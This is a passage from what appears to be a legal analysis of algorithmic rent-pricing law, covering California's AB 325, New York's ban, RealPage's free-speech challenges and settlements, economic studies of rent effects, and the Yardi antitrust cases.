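|---|---|---|
| SB 295 | Hurtado | Prohibit any pricing algorithm that uses competitor data or has learned from it, and require businesses to disclose their use of pricing algorithms |
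| SB 384 | Wahab | Prohibit businesses from setting prices or supply with algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic, sensitive data |
| SB 52 | Pérez | Prohibit vendors from supplying a rent algorithm for two or more landlords in the same market to use, and prohibit nonpublic competitor data in rent algorithms |

All three bills were stricter than AB 325 as enacted, because none made liability depend on an illegal agreement or coercion. SB 295 was the broadest, since it applied to every industry and to both public and private data. SB 52 was closest to the law New York adopted. The Chamber's coalition argued that AB 325 would be redundant if the other bills dealt with the same liability.

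By July 2025 the Senate had passed all three bills, and they were before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. Any that did not become law before the two-year session ended in November 2026 would have to start again as a new bill.

### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 16 October 2025, according to Vinson & Elkins' *New York Enacts S7882 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting*, and it took effect on 15 December. It adds section 340-b to the Donnelly Act, the state's main antitrust statute. The law applies to anyone who owns or manages at least one rented home in the state, including part owners and indirect owners (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025).

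The law concerns software that performs a "coordinating function", which has three steps. The software collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two landlords who do not belong to the same group. It analyses that information or trains an algorithm on it, then recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord. The law exempts products that calculate rent or income limits under rent regulation and affordable housing programmes.

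A landlord violates the law if it "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets or adjusts rents based on such recommendations. This counts as an unlawful agreement, but the law does not specify the other party, and a plaintiff does not have to identify one. If A and B were in New York and knew that their program collected several landlords' rents, each would violate the law by following its recommendations, even though neither knew that the other was a customer.

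Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so it is worse than carelessness. The "should know" standard in California's June text would have covered a careless user. New York's standard protects a landlord who honestly misunderstood how the software worked, but not one who understood it and never expected it to raise rents.

Under a separate rule, vendors may not knowingly or recklessly "facilitate an agreement" between landlords not to compete, and licensing software that performs a coordinating function is one way to do so. Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* reads this as a ban on coordinating for landlords in a way that they could not legally do themselves. A vendor could reply that it licensed software to two landlords separately and that they had no agreement for it to facilitate. A court might accept that defence, because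 the rule for landlords treats each landlord's use of the software as an unlawful agreement but does not clearly create an agreement between the two.

| | AB 325 | New York's section 340-b |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | All | Rented homes |
| Number of users | At least two | One is enough |
| Data | Competitor data, with no exception for public data | Rents, supply or lease dates from at least two landlords, with no exception for public data |
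| What the tool does | Influences a price or commercial term in any way | Recommends rents or other lease terms |
| Agreement | Clause (a) requires an illegal one | The law treats a landlord's use as one, but a vendor must facilitate one |
| Mental state | Section 16729 names none | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Coercion | Clause (b) prohibits it, with or without an agreement | Not mentioned |

New York's law could apply to a tool that only one landlord uses. Suppose a landlord in Albany writes a program that reads two rivals' advertised rents and recommends what rent to charge. AB 325 would not cover the program, because nobody else uses it. But it seems to perform all three steps in New York's law, unless a court decides that reading an advertisement is not collecting data "from" the landlord who posted it.

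New York's law is narrower in other respects. A monthly report of average rents, with no recommendations, could be a common pricing algorithm under California's law but does not perform a coordinating function under New York's. New York's law also has no equivalent of AB 325's ban on coercion.

Connecticut's law falls between the two. It bans the use of "revenue management" software to set rents and took effect on the same day as AB 325. Like New York's law, it covers only housing, but according to Morrison Foerster it exempts publicly available competitor data.

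### City bans and RealPage's free-speech challenges

Some cities acted before either state did. San Francisco passed its ban in 2024, and Vinson & Elkins also names Jersey City, Philadelphia and Seattle. San Francisco's ordinance prohibits selling or using software that uses rivals' nonpublic data to recommend rents or occupancy levels. It resembles the January draft of AB 325 but covers only housing. AB 325 does not mention local bans, and a San Francisco landlord probably has to comply with both the state law and the city ordinance.

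Berkeley passed a similar ban in March 2025. RealPage, whose software had prompted many of these laws, sued the city a few weeks later and argued that the ban violated its First Amendment right to free speech. In November 2025 it sued New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, in federal court in Manhattan with the same argument.

RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls New York's law the "Rent Advice Statute". The company argues that its software gives landlords advice, and that the state has made it illegal to give or receive that advice. On this view, software that recommends a rent of $2,100 deserves the same protection as a consultant who recommends that rent. RealPage is in effect arguing that the law should not treat an algorithm more harshly than a person, whereas Ohlhausen used Bob to argue against treating it more leniently.

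James replied that the law is an ordinary antitrust provision. She accused RealPage of trying to weaken antitrust enforcement and the long-standing limits on commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech (May, 2026, *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*). RealPage answered that the state could not escape the First Amendment by using an "antitrust" label (Vickers, 2026, *RealPage says 'antitrust' label can't block NY rent-setting law challenge*).

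James is right that antitrust law can punish words. The First Amendment does not protect competitors who fix prices by talking or writing to one another, because they have made an illegal agreement. But New York's rule for landlords applies even if no landlord has made an agreement with another, so the state cannot rely on that reason alone.

On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni granted RealPage a preliminary injunction that stops the state from enforcing the rule for landlords while the case continues. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws*, reports that she considered RealPage's recommendations commercial speech even though software generates them. New York therefore had to show a reasonable fit between the rule and its goals, and she thought the state would probably fail. She called the decision a "close call". In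 the words of Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, she found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that James has asked the court to reconsider its decision and cancel the injunction. RealPage has opposed her request. The injunction covers only part of the law.

A year earlier, another judge in the same court, Jed Rakoff, had dismissed a free-speech challenge to a different New York pricing law, which requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has set a personalised price. He applied a low level of scrutiny, as the law firm BCLP's *Is the Price Right?* (2025) explains. The two decisions are compatible because courts are generally more willing to uphold a duty to disclose a fact than a ban on giving advice.

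Devlin expects Caproni's reasoning to matter most for laws that restrict pricing recommendations, whether they regulate the vendor or the business that follows the advice. Caproni's decision does not bind California's courts, and AB 325 should be easier to defend than New York's law. Clause (a) restricts a recommendation only when it is part of an illegal agreement, and clause (b) prohibits only coercing someone to follow one. The April 2025 text would have been much harder to defend, because it prohibited vendors from supplying a recommendation tool to competitors even without an agreement or a threat.

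San Francisco's ban has the same weakness, since it applies even without an agreement or coercion. The city could argue that its ban fits its purpose better than New York's, because it prohibits only advice that uses rivals' private data and still lets landlords take advice based on public rents. If the case were as close as New York's, that difference might be enough for the city to win.

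## RealPage and rent recommendations built on rivals' private data

RealPage's free-speech suits challenge laws that its software prompted, while the older cases against the company accuse it of breaking ordinary antitrust law. Dozens of tenants sued after ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published an investigation of the software in 2022. The Justice Department filed its own suit in August 2024 and added six of the country's largest landlords as defendants in January 2025. RealPage and several landlords have settled before any trial, so the government's account of the software remains an allegation.

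### What landlords supplied

RealPage sold three pricing programs: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought in 2017. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for such software.

According to the Justice Department, AIRM and YieldStar collected each client's lease and application records every night. The two programs priced about 3 million flats, but RealPage had data on more than 16 million, because clients of three of its other products had also agreed to share their records. Some of those landlords set their rents by hand, so they supplied data for their rivals' recommendations without receiving recommendations themselves. RealPage also made more than 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about rents, discounts and empty flats.

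The pooled data was especially useful for setting renewal rents. A landlord can look up what a rival is asking for an empty apartment, but no website shows what the rival charges tenants who renew.

LRO users, by contrast, typed in rivals' rents each week, having found them on websites or asked the rivals directly. Some asked whether RealPage could enter other LRO users' rents for them. A 2018 training document told them that it could not, because that might be illegal price collusion. The Justice Department argued that AIRM and YieldStar used their users' rents in exactly this way. The document would make it harder for RealPage to tell a jury that nobody there had seen the risk, though it doesn't settle what the law is.

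### How the program limited rent cuts

For each type of flat, AIRM and YieldStar chose similar buildings nearby and used their signed leases to work out a lowest and a highest market rent. Suppose the range for Landlord A's one-bedroom flats is $1,900 to $2,300, and A charges $2,000. The programs had special rules, which the government calls guardrails, for several situations:

| Situation | What the program recommended to A |
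|---|---|
| Only a rent below $1,900 would fill the building | No less than $1,900 |
| A wants ten new tenants, but the program predicts too little demand | The rent that earned the most from a smaller number of tenants |
| A has reached its occupancy target, but a few flats are still empty | $2,300, the top of the range |
| Today's best rent would bring in less revenue than yesterday's | The recent average rent |

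The program could recommend more than $2,300 but never less than $1,900. Some landlords complained that it would not lower rents even when they had too many empty flats.

A landlord acting alone might also choose to leave flats empty, because eight tenants at $2,200 a month pay $17,600 in total, while ten at $1,700 pay $17,000. The guardrails are more suspicious where they overrode the program's calculation. The government quotes a RealPage data scientist who explained that the model had calculated a lower rent and the rule prevented the reduction.

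Rivals' data also affected the price of each lease length. If many nearby flats were due to become vacant in twelve months, the program could raise the price of a twelve-month lease so that tenants would choose eleven or thirteen months, and A would not have to compete for new tenants when many other landlords were doing the same. This adjustment could only raise a price, and it applied even if A's manager had rejected the program's recommended rent.

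### How RealPage encouraged landlords to accept

A manager could accept all of the day's recommendations at once but had to reject them one by one, with a written reason for each. RealPage told managers to cite something the program could not take into account, such as nearby construction, rather than just a preference for a different rent. The reason went to a pricing adviser, who usually worked for RealPage. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's boss.

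Auto-accept applied recommended rents without a manager's review. By default, it accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, though landlords could change these limits or switch the feature off. With a further setting, it also applied larger changes in part, up to the limit. If A charged $2,000 and the program recommended $2,100, the 3% limit would raise the rent to $2,060. RealPage told its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to switch auto-accept on with a limit of 0%, which changed nothing at first but meant the landlords only had to agree to a higher limit later.

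Even so, landlords often departed from the recommendations. Between January 2017 and June 2023, the final rent for new leases was within 1% of the recommended rent only 40% to 50% of the time. The Justice Department cites a wider measure, by which more than 85% of final rents were within 5% of the recommendation. But this measure can count managers who ignored the program. A manager who simply kept the rent at $2,000 would be within 5% of a recommendation as high as about $2,105.

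RealPage's recommendations were harder to ignore than those that failed to keep prices high in the laboratory experiment, because rejecting one took more work and might involve the manager's boss. But the acceptance figures do not show how much difference this made, since nobody knows what rents managers would have chosen without the program.

### What landlords told one another

The government also alleged that landlords shared their plans directly. In September 2020, a director at Camden asked a counterpart at LivCor, also a defendant landlord, how its renewal increases were going. The two exchanged figures, and Camden later raised a limit on its own increases to match LivCor's gains.

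RealPage also held monthly meetings for its users. In the written chat of a May 2021 meeting, representatives of fifteen landlords described their plans for renewal rents and discounts within about fifteen minutes. Most said they were raising rents. Willow Bridge's representative wrote, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?", followed by a smiley face. A defence lawyer could argue that the question was a joke, but the competitors had just told one another what they intended to charge, which is much closer to traditional price fixing than two landlords separately licensing a program.

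### The government's two theories and RealPage's defence

The Justice Department and the states made two claims under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software.

The government's first theory is that landlords agreed to share confidential information. Each landlord allegedly gave RealPage its lease data knowing that the program would use the data to price rivals' apartments, and that the landlord would benefit from rivals' data in return. The government alleged that the landlords made this agreement with one another as well as with RealPage. The agreement among landlords would be the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, although it would be an agreement about data and not necessarily about rents.

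The second theory is that the licences aligned rents. Each landlord agreed with RealPage to use the program as designed, and the government claims that these agreements together harmed competition. Under this theory, the government does not have to prove that the landlords agreed with one another on rents, but the rule of reason applies because the agreements are vertical.

In both claims, the government prepared for that test by defining local markets and alleging that the landlords had power in them. In the smaller areas it listed, landlords used AIRM or YieldStar to price about 26% to 69% of the relevant flats.

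RealPage replied that its software used anonymous, combined data and only suggested rents, and that customers accepted its suggestions less than half the time (Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*). One of its lawyers has said that the company's use of data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

The low acceptance rate is a weak answer to the first theory, because even if A rejected every recommendation, the program would still use A's leases to recommend rents to A's rivals. It is a better answer to the second, because rents are less likely to move together if landlords keep changing the recommended ones, but it is not a complete answer, since members of a cartel can agree on a price and then cheat.

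Anonymity is a weaker defense for RealPage. Landlord A could not look up what a particular tenant in landlord B's building paid, but it could see the smoothed range of market rents on a chart. A also did not need to see B's leases if the program was already using them to set A's rent.

### The settlements

Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, settled with the Justice Department in August 2025. It agreed not to use pricing software that relies on rivals' confidential data, and to cooperate in the rest of the case. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina approved the settlement in its *Final Judgment* (2026), entered on 2 March. Greystar also agreed to pay $7 million to California and eight other states, according to Courthouse News.

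LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed in June 2026 to pay the same nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The average per state is less than $800,000, which is below California's new maximum civil penalty for a single violation.

Other landlords settled with the federal government, starting with Cortland in January 2025. The Justice Department filed a proposed judgment against Willow Bridge in July 2026.

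RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department, filed on 24 November 2025, included no payment and no admission of wrongdoing (Real Estate News, 2025). Critics objected to the terms, but the department told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The court approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

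That settlement did not include the states, and North Carolina's Attorney General confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's case was continuing. RealPage then argued that the federal settlement left the states with nothing to sue over. In September 2026 a group of states asked the court to reject that argument (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

The tenants recovered far more money through their class action against RealPage and about 50 large owners and managers, which ended in settlements worth $359,925,000. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) cites a filing of 15 October 2026 that reported the court's approval. The class includes anyone who rented a flat in a building licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. The settling companies denied wrongdoing, and the official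 settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who was right.

In July 2026 the judge in the tenants' case ruled that the class settlements bar the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia from seeking damages for residents. They may still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). California was not part of that ruling, but its Attorney General could face the same objection if he sought damages for tenants covered by the settlements.

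### What RealPage has to change

The main terms below come from the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), the version filed in November.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | RealPage may not use other owners' private data, with a narrow exception for buildings that have less than two years of their own records |
| Age of training data | Other owners' private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force |
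| Geography | Models trained on that data may not identify differences between areas smaller than a state |
| Auto-accept | RealPage may offer it only if each user sets its own limits |
| Guardrails | Limits on daily rent changes must be the same in both directions, and the program may not reduce a landlord's leasing target |
| Rejecting a recommendation | RealPage may not discourage it or reward landlords for accepting |
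| Monitoring | A court-appointed monitor serves for three years, with a possible 18-month extension, and can inspect the program's code |
| Duration | Seven years, but the government can end the judgment after four |

The state-level limit matters because tenants look for apartments locally. A model trained on old leases from all over California can learn that demand usually rises in summer, but not that rents in one part of Oakland are about to go up.

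RealPage may still use public data, including advertised rents. The judgment is also more lenient about data that a landlord enters itself. If landlord A finds out landlord B's private rents and types them in, RealPage may not train a model on them or show them to other landlords, but the judgment doesn't stop the program from using them to recommend A's rent. A could still break antitrust law by how it got the information.

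The judgment expressly leaves states and cities free to impose other requirements on private data, and RealPage must still obey state laws, including stricter ones.

### Whether the software raised rents

The most detailed evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). The two economists identified by hand which management companies had adopted pricing software, and combined this with data on rents and occupancy in individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. Landlords who used the software responded more to the market than others did, charging lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries.

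The result for downturns supports RealPage's claim that its software can lower rents, and it counts against the government's allegation that the guardrails resisted rent cuts in weak markets. Both could still be true, because the study ends before RealPage launched AIRM in 2020 and most of the government's examples are from later years.

Landlords can price responsively without coordinating, so Calder-Wang and Kim also tested whether users of the same software priced like independent competitors. Suppose landlord A raises its rent and loses ten tenants, four of whom move to landlord B. If A cares only about its own profit, it has lost all ten. If A and B want to maximise their combined profit, they have lost only six, so a higher rent is more attractive. The economists estimated how tenants choose between buildings, calculated the rents each assumption predicts, and compared both predictions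 with actual rents.

Joint profit maximisation fitted better for landlords that used the same software. The estimated rent increase averaged $25 a month on each of about 4.2 million flats. The test did not favour coordination between users of different software, according to slides from the same month by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026). This matters because a general rise in local demand should have affected both groups. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the increase reported in the slides is $53 a month, more than twice the paper's figure.

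The slides also warn that the result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". The test can show which of two models fits the rents better, but both models may be somewhat wrong. The result might also depend on how well the landlords without software set their rents. If they often charged too little by mistake, their rents are a poor guide to competitive rents.

Alternatively, better information may have raised rents without any coordination. A might see many applications for its own flats but hesitate to raise the rent, in case it was just a lucky month. If pooled data showed strong demand all over town, A could raise the rent with confidence, whatever B did. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from collusion. In court, higher rents caused by pooled information would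 support the government's first theory but would do little to show that landlords had agreed on rents.

Economists also disagree about what a small effect means. An article in PYMNTS, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, argues that fixed capacity can explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is so small. If a landlord's building is nearly full, it cannot take many of the tenants who leave a rival's building, so the two landlords gain less by coordinating. A small rise in rents therefore does not prove that they are competing. The article also points out that a landlord may sensibly keep a flat empty for a while in the hope of a better rent, so empty flats are not proof of collusion.

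The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (December 2024) put the cost higher, at $70 a month for the average renter in a building that used the software, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. These figures imply about 4.5 million flats, close to Calder-Wang and Kim's number, so the estimates differ mainly in the monthly cost per flat.

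The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) explains the method. A building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 4.8% of its demand if it acts alone, because tenants can easily go elsewhere, but only about 1.9% if every building does the same. It places the software's users between these two figures according to their share of the local market. If they had 20% of a city's apartments, a joint 1% increase would lose them about 4.2% of their demand, and a standard pricing formula would raise a $2,000 rent to about $2,074, with costs unchanged.

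This calculation is best read as an estimate of what full coordination would cost. It assumes that the software's users price like a single company, so it can't show that they did. It also isn't independent evidence, because both percentages come from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study.

A project at the UC Berkeley School of Information offers weaker evidence. It found that buildings using RealPage charged $0.27 more per square foot. If that is a monthly figure, it comes to $216 for an 800-square-foot flat, nearly nine times Calder-Wang and Kim's $25. Such a large gap suggests that the buildings differed in other ways the project did not fully account for.

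*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) describes a "well-supported consensus" that pricing software raises rents above competitive levels. "Consensus" is too strong a word, because the same paper cites research that found no market-wide rent increase from RealPage's purchase of LRO in 2017. That research does not show that the software has no effect on rents, however, since most LRO users continued to enter rivals' rents themselves after the purchase.

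If Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate is right, tenants in 4.2 million apartments overpaid by a total of about $105 million a month. The class settlement would cover less than four months of that, although some of those apartments may have been priced by other companies' software.

### How AB 325 would apply

AB 325 took effect after the conduct in these cases, so it is unlikely to govern them. But suppose A and B had used AIRM in Sacramento this year, just as the government described it. The program would clearly be a common pricing algorithm:

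| Element | Alleged fact | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A methodology | The program applied the same trained model to clients' buildings | Yes |
| Two or more users | A, B and many other landlords licensed it | Yes |
| Competitor data | It used rivals' leases in training and again when recommending rents | Yes |
| Influence on a price or commercial term | It recommended rents and adjusted the price of each lease length | Yes |

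RealPage could not avoid AB 325's definition of a common pricing algorithm by showing that landlords rejected most of its recommendations, because the definition covers algorithms that only recommend prices. LRO would probably qualify too, because its users all used the same method to turn competitor data into a rent, even though they entered the data themselves.

Clause (a) would still require an agreement that illegally restrains trade. In the earlier example, A and B licensed a program without knowing about each other. As RealPage's clients, they would at least have known that the program pooled landlords' private leases, because RealPage advertised this. A court could infer that each shared its data on the understanding that its rivals would do the same. This is a stronger case than *Gibson*, which involved no sharing of confidential information.

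However, landlords can agree to share data without agreeing on rents. If a court applied the rule of reason, the tenants would have to show that the landlords had market power in Sacramento and that sharing data harmed competition there. The federal complaint might not help them much, because none of the ten metropolitan areas it lists as markets is in California, though it also relies on smaller local areas. Calder-Wang and Kim's national average would not prove what happened in Sacramento either.

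The tenants would have a much easier case if A and B had told each other about their renewal increases, as Camden and LivCor allegedly did. The tenants could then argue that the landlords had agreed on rents and used the program to carry out the agreement. But they would need such evidence about A and B, because messages between other landlords would not show that every RealPage customer had joined a conspiracy.

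Clause (b) does not require an agreement, but the alleged pressure may not amount to coercion. Having to write a reason and argue with an adviser is annoying for a manager, but A chose the advisory service and could still override a recommendation or switch off auto-accept. This pressure is much milder than the threat in the earlier example, where a vendor threatened to cut off A's accounting system.

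RealPage's revised software probably still meets AB 325's definition of a common pricing algorithm. Under the federal judgment, it may use public rents and train its models on rivals' older leases, and AB 325 makes no exception for either. But landlords that license the software no longer exchange current private lease data with their rivals through it. Without that exchange, tenants would find it much harder to prove an illegal agreement.

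## Yardi and shared rent software without shared private data

Yardi Systems, a California company that competes with RealPage, sells a rent-setting program called Revenue IQ, formerly RENTmaximizer. Renters have sued Yardi and its customers in two courts with nearly the same allegation, that landlords gave Yardi their private leasing data so that it could price their rivals' flats. In *Duffy v. Yardi*, a federal judge in Seattle ruled in December 2024 that this would be price fixing if true. Ten months later, in *Mach v. Yardi*, a state judge in Oakland found no evidence for the allegation.

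The renters in Mach had no pooled data to rely on, so they argued that the landlords had broken the law just by adopting the same program. Under that theory, two landlords who licensed the program without knowing about each other would be liable.

### What the Duffy renters alleged

Two former tenants in Washington State sued Yardi and ten landlords under section 1 of the Sherman Act. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2024), they alleged a conspiracy that began in 2011. Each landlord had a licence from Yardi, and the landlords had allegedly agreed with one another to supply private data, use Yardi's program and follow its recommendations, on the understanding that Yardi would recommend rents above the competitive level.

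The renters' main evidence for an agreement among landlords was Yardi's advertising, which allegedly promised landlords higher rents than a competitive market would give them. Existing customers said publicly that they no longer had to guess at the market, offer discounts or worry about rivals undercutting them. Judge Robert Lasnik compared this to *Interstate Circuit*, the case about the cinema chain's letter to eight film distributors. He thought the advertising could be an invitation to join a common plan, and that landlords accepted it by signing up and handing over their data.

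The comparison isn't perfect, because each distributor could see the other seven names on the letter. Yardi advertised to landlords in general and kept adding customers, so its earliest customers can't have known who would follow.

Lasnik also relied on plus factors, which are facts beyond similar pricing that suggest competitors agreed. Following the judge in the tenants' case against RealPage, he reasoned that it makes little sense for a landlord to give private data to a company that will use it to price rivals' flats, unless the rivals share theirs too. He also thought that raising rents regardless of how many flats were empty would hurt a landlord whose rivals didn't do the same.

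The defendants replied that the renters were trying to "manufacture a Sherman Act violation" from ten independent decisions to buy a product, Multifamily Dive reported. They also argued that Yardi only automated what a landlord could do with a calculator and its rivals' public rents. Lasnik could not accept that argument on a motion to dismiss, because the renters had alleged that the data was private. He also would not assume that landlords had paid for recommendations and then ignored them.

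### Why Lasnik applied the per se rule

Holland & Knight (2024) called the decision the first to apply the per se rule to this kind of claim. Lasnik treated the alleged scheme as ordinary price fixing through an intermediary and quoted Ohlhausen's description of such arrangements as hub-and-spoke conspiracies. Landlords who agree to charge whatever Yardi recommends have agreed on a method of setting rents, even if none of them knows what next month's rent will be.

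The per se rule helped the renters because they would not have to prove market power. The landlords said they owned too few apartments, too far apart, to affect rents.

Lasnik called the case "remarkably similar" to the RealPage tenants' case, in which the judge had applied the rule of reason a year earlier. Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024) described an apparent split among the lower courts. Part of the difficulty is that the renters alleged two kinds of agreement. Courts usually judge an agreement to share information under the rule of reason, while an agreement among competitors to follow a common set of prices is price fixing. If the Duffy renters prove only that landlords shared data, the per se rule may no longer apply.

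Lasnik also said the defendants could still defeat the case by showing that Yardi had advertised the program differently, that they had given it no private data, or that they had often ignored its recommendations. Yardi won in California by proving something close to the second of these.

### What the source code showed in Mach

Renters Victor Mach and Chelsea Stephney sued Yardi and several landlords under the Cartwright Act in February 2024. They alleged a "give to get" deal, in which each landlord supplied its confidential data in return for rent recommendations based on everyone else's. Judge Michael Markman allowed the case to proceed in August 2024 (Schaeffer, Di Vincenzo et al., 2025, *The Latest Intelligence*). The two sides then agreed to investigate first whether the software used one customer's data to calculate another's recommendations, and Yardi gave the renters its source code.

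Markman's order of 6 October 2025 describes three kinds of data:

| Data | Source | Use in the program |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord's own rents and leases | The landlord | Recommendations for that landlord only |
| Rents at comparable buildings | Yardi's databases, which its callers helped to fill | Could affect the recommended rent |
| Nationwide coefficients | Aggregated data from across the system | Helped forecast how many of the landlord's flats would be available in 30 days |

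The defendants' expert concluded from the code that the program never shared confidential pricing information between users or used one landlord's confidential data to set another's rent. Markman found that the program was incapable of using the rents one landlord entered to generate a recommendation for another. Landlords, not the program, chose the comparable buildings, usually three to five for each type of flat.

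To find out what other buildings charged, Yardi had agents phone landlords and pretend to be looking for a flat. The agents were told not to reveal whom they worked for or that they were preparing a survey. The renters called this subterfuge, but it helped Yardi's defence, because a landlord who is tricked into quoting a rent has not agreed to share it with competitors. Markman thought the practice looked like "the exact opposite" of a give-to-get arrangement.

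He did accept that a rent can be both public and commercially sensitive. Anyone can phone a building and learn its asking rent, and a rival may still find that information valuable. But the information's sensitivity could not show that landlords had agreed to supply it.

The coefficients are the hardest part of the evidence to assess. They belonged to an optional rule that adjusted a landlord's own data for seasonal changes. Suppose A's records suggest that ten flats will be available next month, but nationwide trends show that departures that month are usually 20% higher than those records imply. The program might then forecast twelve and recommend a different rent.

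Markman described the source of the coefficients only as "aggregated system data", which included prices. If some of it came from customers' leases, each customer had a very small influence on the others' forecasts, so the separation between customers was not quite complete. But a landlord in Oakland can't use a national seasonal pattern to learn what the landlord across the street is about to charge. The RealPage settlement similarly sets a state-level limit on what models may learn from rivals' leases.

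### Why the court found no rim

At summary judgment, Yardi and the two landlords that joined its motion first had to show there was no price-fixing agreement. The renters then needed evidence that tended "to exclude the possibility" that the landlords had acted independently.

The only agreements in evidence were the software licences, which connected each landlord to Yardi. Markman found no explicit or implicit agreement among the landlords themselves, which a hub-and-spoke conspiracy requires. The renters pointed to marketing in which Yardi boasted that the program raised rents. But the marketing did not suggest that Yardi used one customer's private data to price another's flats, and a vendor can promise higher revenue without organising a cartel.

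The renters then changed their theory, arguing that the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to "jointly adopt" a common algorithm to beat the market, and that the data it used was therefore irrelevant. Markman rejected this argument for two reasons and mentioned a further obstacle.

He first compared the case with one about pork producers, who had allegedly accepted an invitation to join industry reports meant to raise prices and cut output. The test in that case requires a common unlawful plan in which each member takes part and knows enough to infer that others must be involved, even without knowing exactly who or how many they are. The reports began with a list of participants, so each producer knew who else had joined. The renters in Mach could point only to separate licences.

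Markman also held that adopting common software is not in itself an antitrust violation. He relied on *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the federal decision about hotel software. Cendyn's recommendations left hotels free to set their own prices, and Markman thought Yardi's left landlords free to do the same.

The new theory faced a further obstacle because it would probably fall under the rule of reason. The renters had proposed a statewide class, and Markman expected it to be "exceptionally difficult" to prove market power over rental housing across all of California. He did not base his decision on this point.

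After a first phase of discovery about data, Markman decided that these renters had no evidence of an agreement. He did not decide whether the program raised rents, because he did not need to. Yardi (2025) therefore went too far in saying that it had "conclusively proven" that its software was a legitimate tool.

### Where the two cases stand

The clerk served the Mach judgment on 20 October 2025, and the losing side normally has 60 days from then to appeal. There is no public report of an appeal, so the judgment is probably final. It is a trial court ruling, so it does not bind other California judges.

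Yardi presented the same source-code evidence in Duffy and asked Lasnik for summary judgment in November 2025. By then one defendant, FPI Management, had agreed to settle for $2.8 million, according to Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. In March 2026 Lasnik dismissed ten out-of-state property managers because his court had no jurisdiction over them, not because of any finding about whether they had conspired. Yardi and the defendants with ties to Washington remained in the case, Multifamily Dive reported.

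Lasnik has since denied most of Yardi's motion and allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords, as Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* reports. The federal case therefore continues, despite the source code that ended the California case. Lasnik has not found that anyone conspired, and Yardi may still win once the renters have seen the landlords' evidence.

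### Whether adopting the same program can be an agreement

In *Algorithm Price Fixing Ruling May Lower Antitrust Claims Bar*, Goodman, Naranjo and Holtz read Duffy as holding that merely accepting Yardi's invitation was enough to infer an agreement. But Lasnik described that invitation as an offer to trade private data for higher rents without fear of being undercut. A landlord who buys a program that uses only that landlord's records and public rents has not accepted that offer, so Duffy does not establish that using the same software is enough to infer an agreement.

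A better test is whether a landlord would have bought the program if no rival had. A program that forecasts vacancies and tracks nearby rents is worth paying for even if no other landlord uses it. If two landlords each buy one for those reasons, their purchases are almost no evidence of an agreement between them.

Suppose the program told every customer to charge $2,200. In the earlier example, a landlord that charged $2,200 while its rival charged $2,000 took in $25,000 a month less than if it had matched the rival. A would therefore have no good reason to keep following the program unless it expected B to do the same. If A did keep following it, that would be some evidence of coordination, even if the program contained no private data. This resembles Lasnik's point about landlords who raise rents regardless of empty flats.

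It might not be enough evidence, though, because a landlord acting alone may also choose to leave flats empty. And even if A expected B to follow, the law allows A to act on a guess about what B will do. The renters would need evidence of a commitment between the landlords, such as a landlord that refused to sign until its rivals had, or a Yardi salesperson who passed assurances between them.

### Mach under AB 325

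Markman issued his order on the day that Governor Newsom signed AB 325. If the renters sued today over this year's use of the same program, with the same evidence, Revenue IQ would probably count as a common pricing algorithm, because many landlords use it and it can use rents at competing buildings to recommend a client's rents. AB 325 has no exception for public data or for data that a vendor obtains by trickery, so the phone calls that helped Yardi disprove an agreement would help the renters show that Revenue IQ meets the definition.

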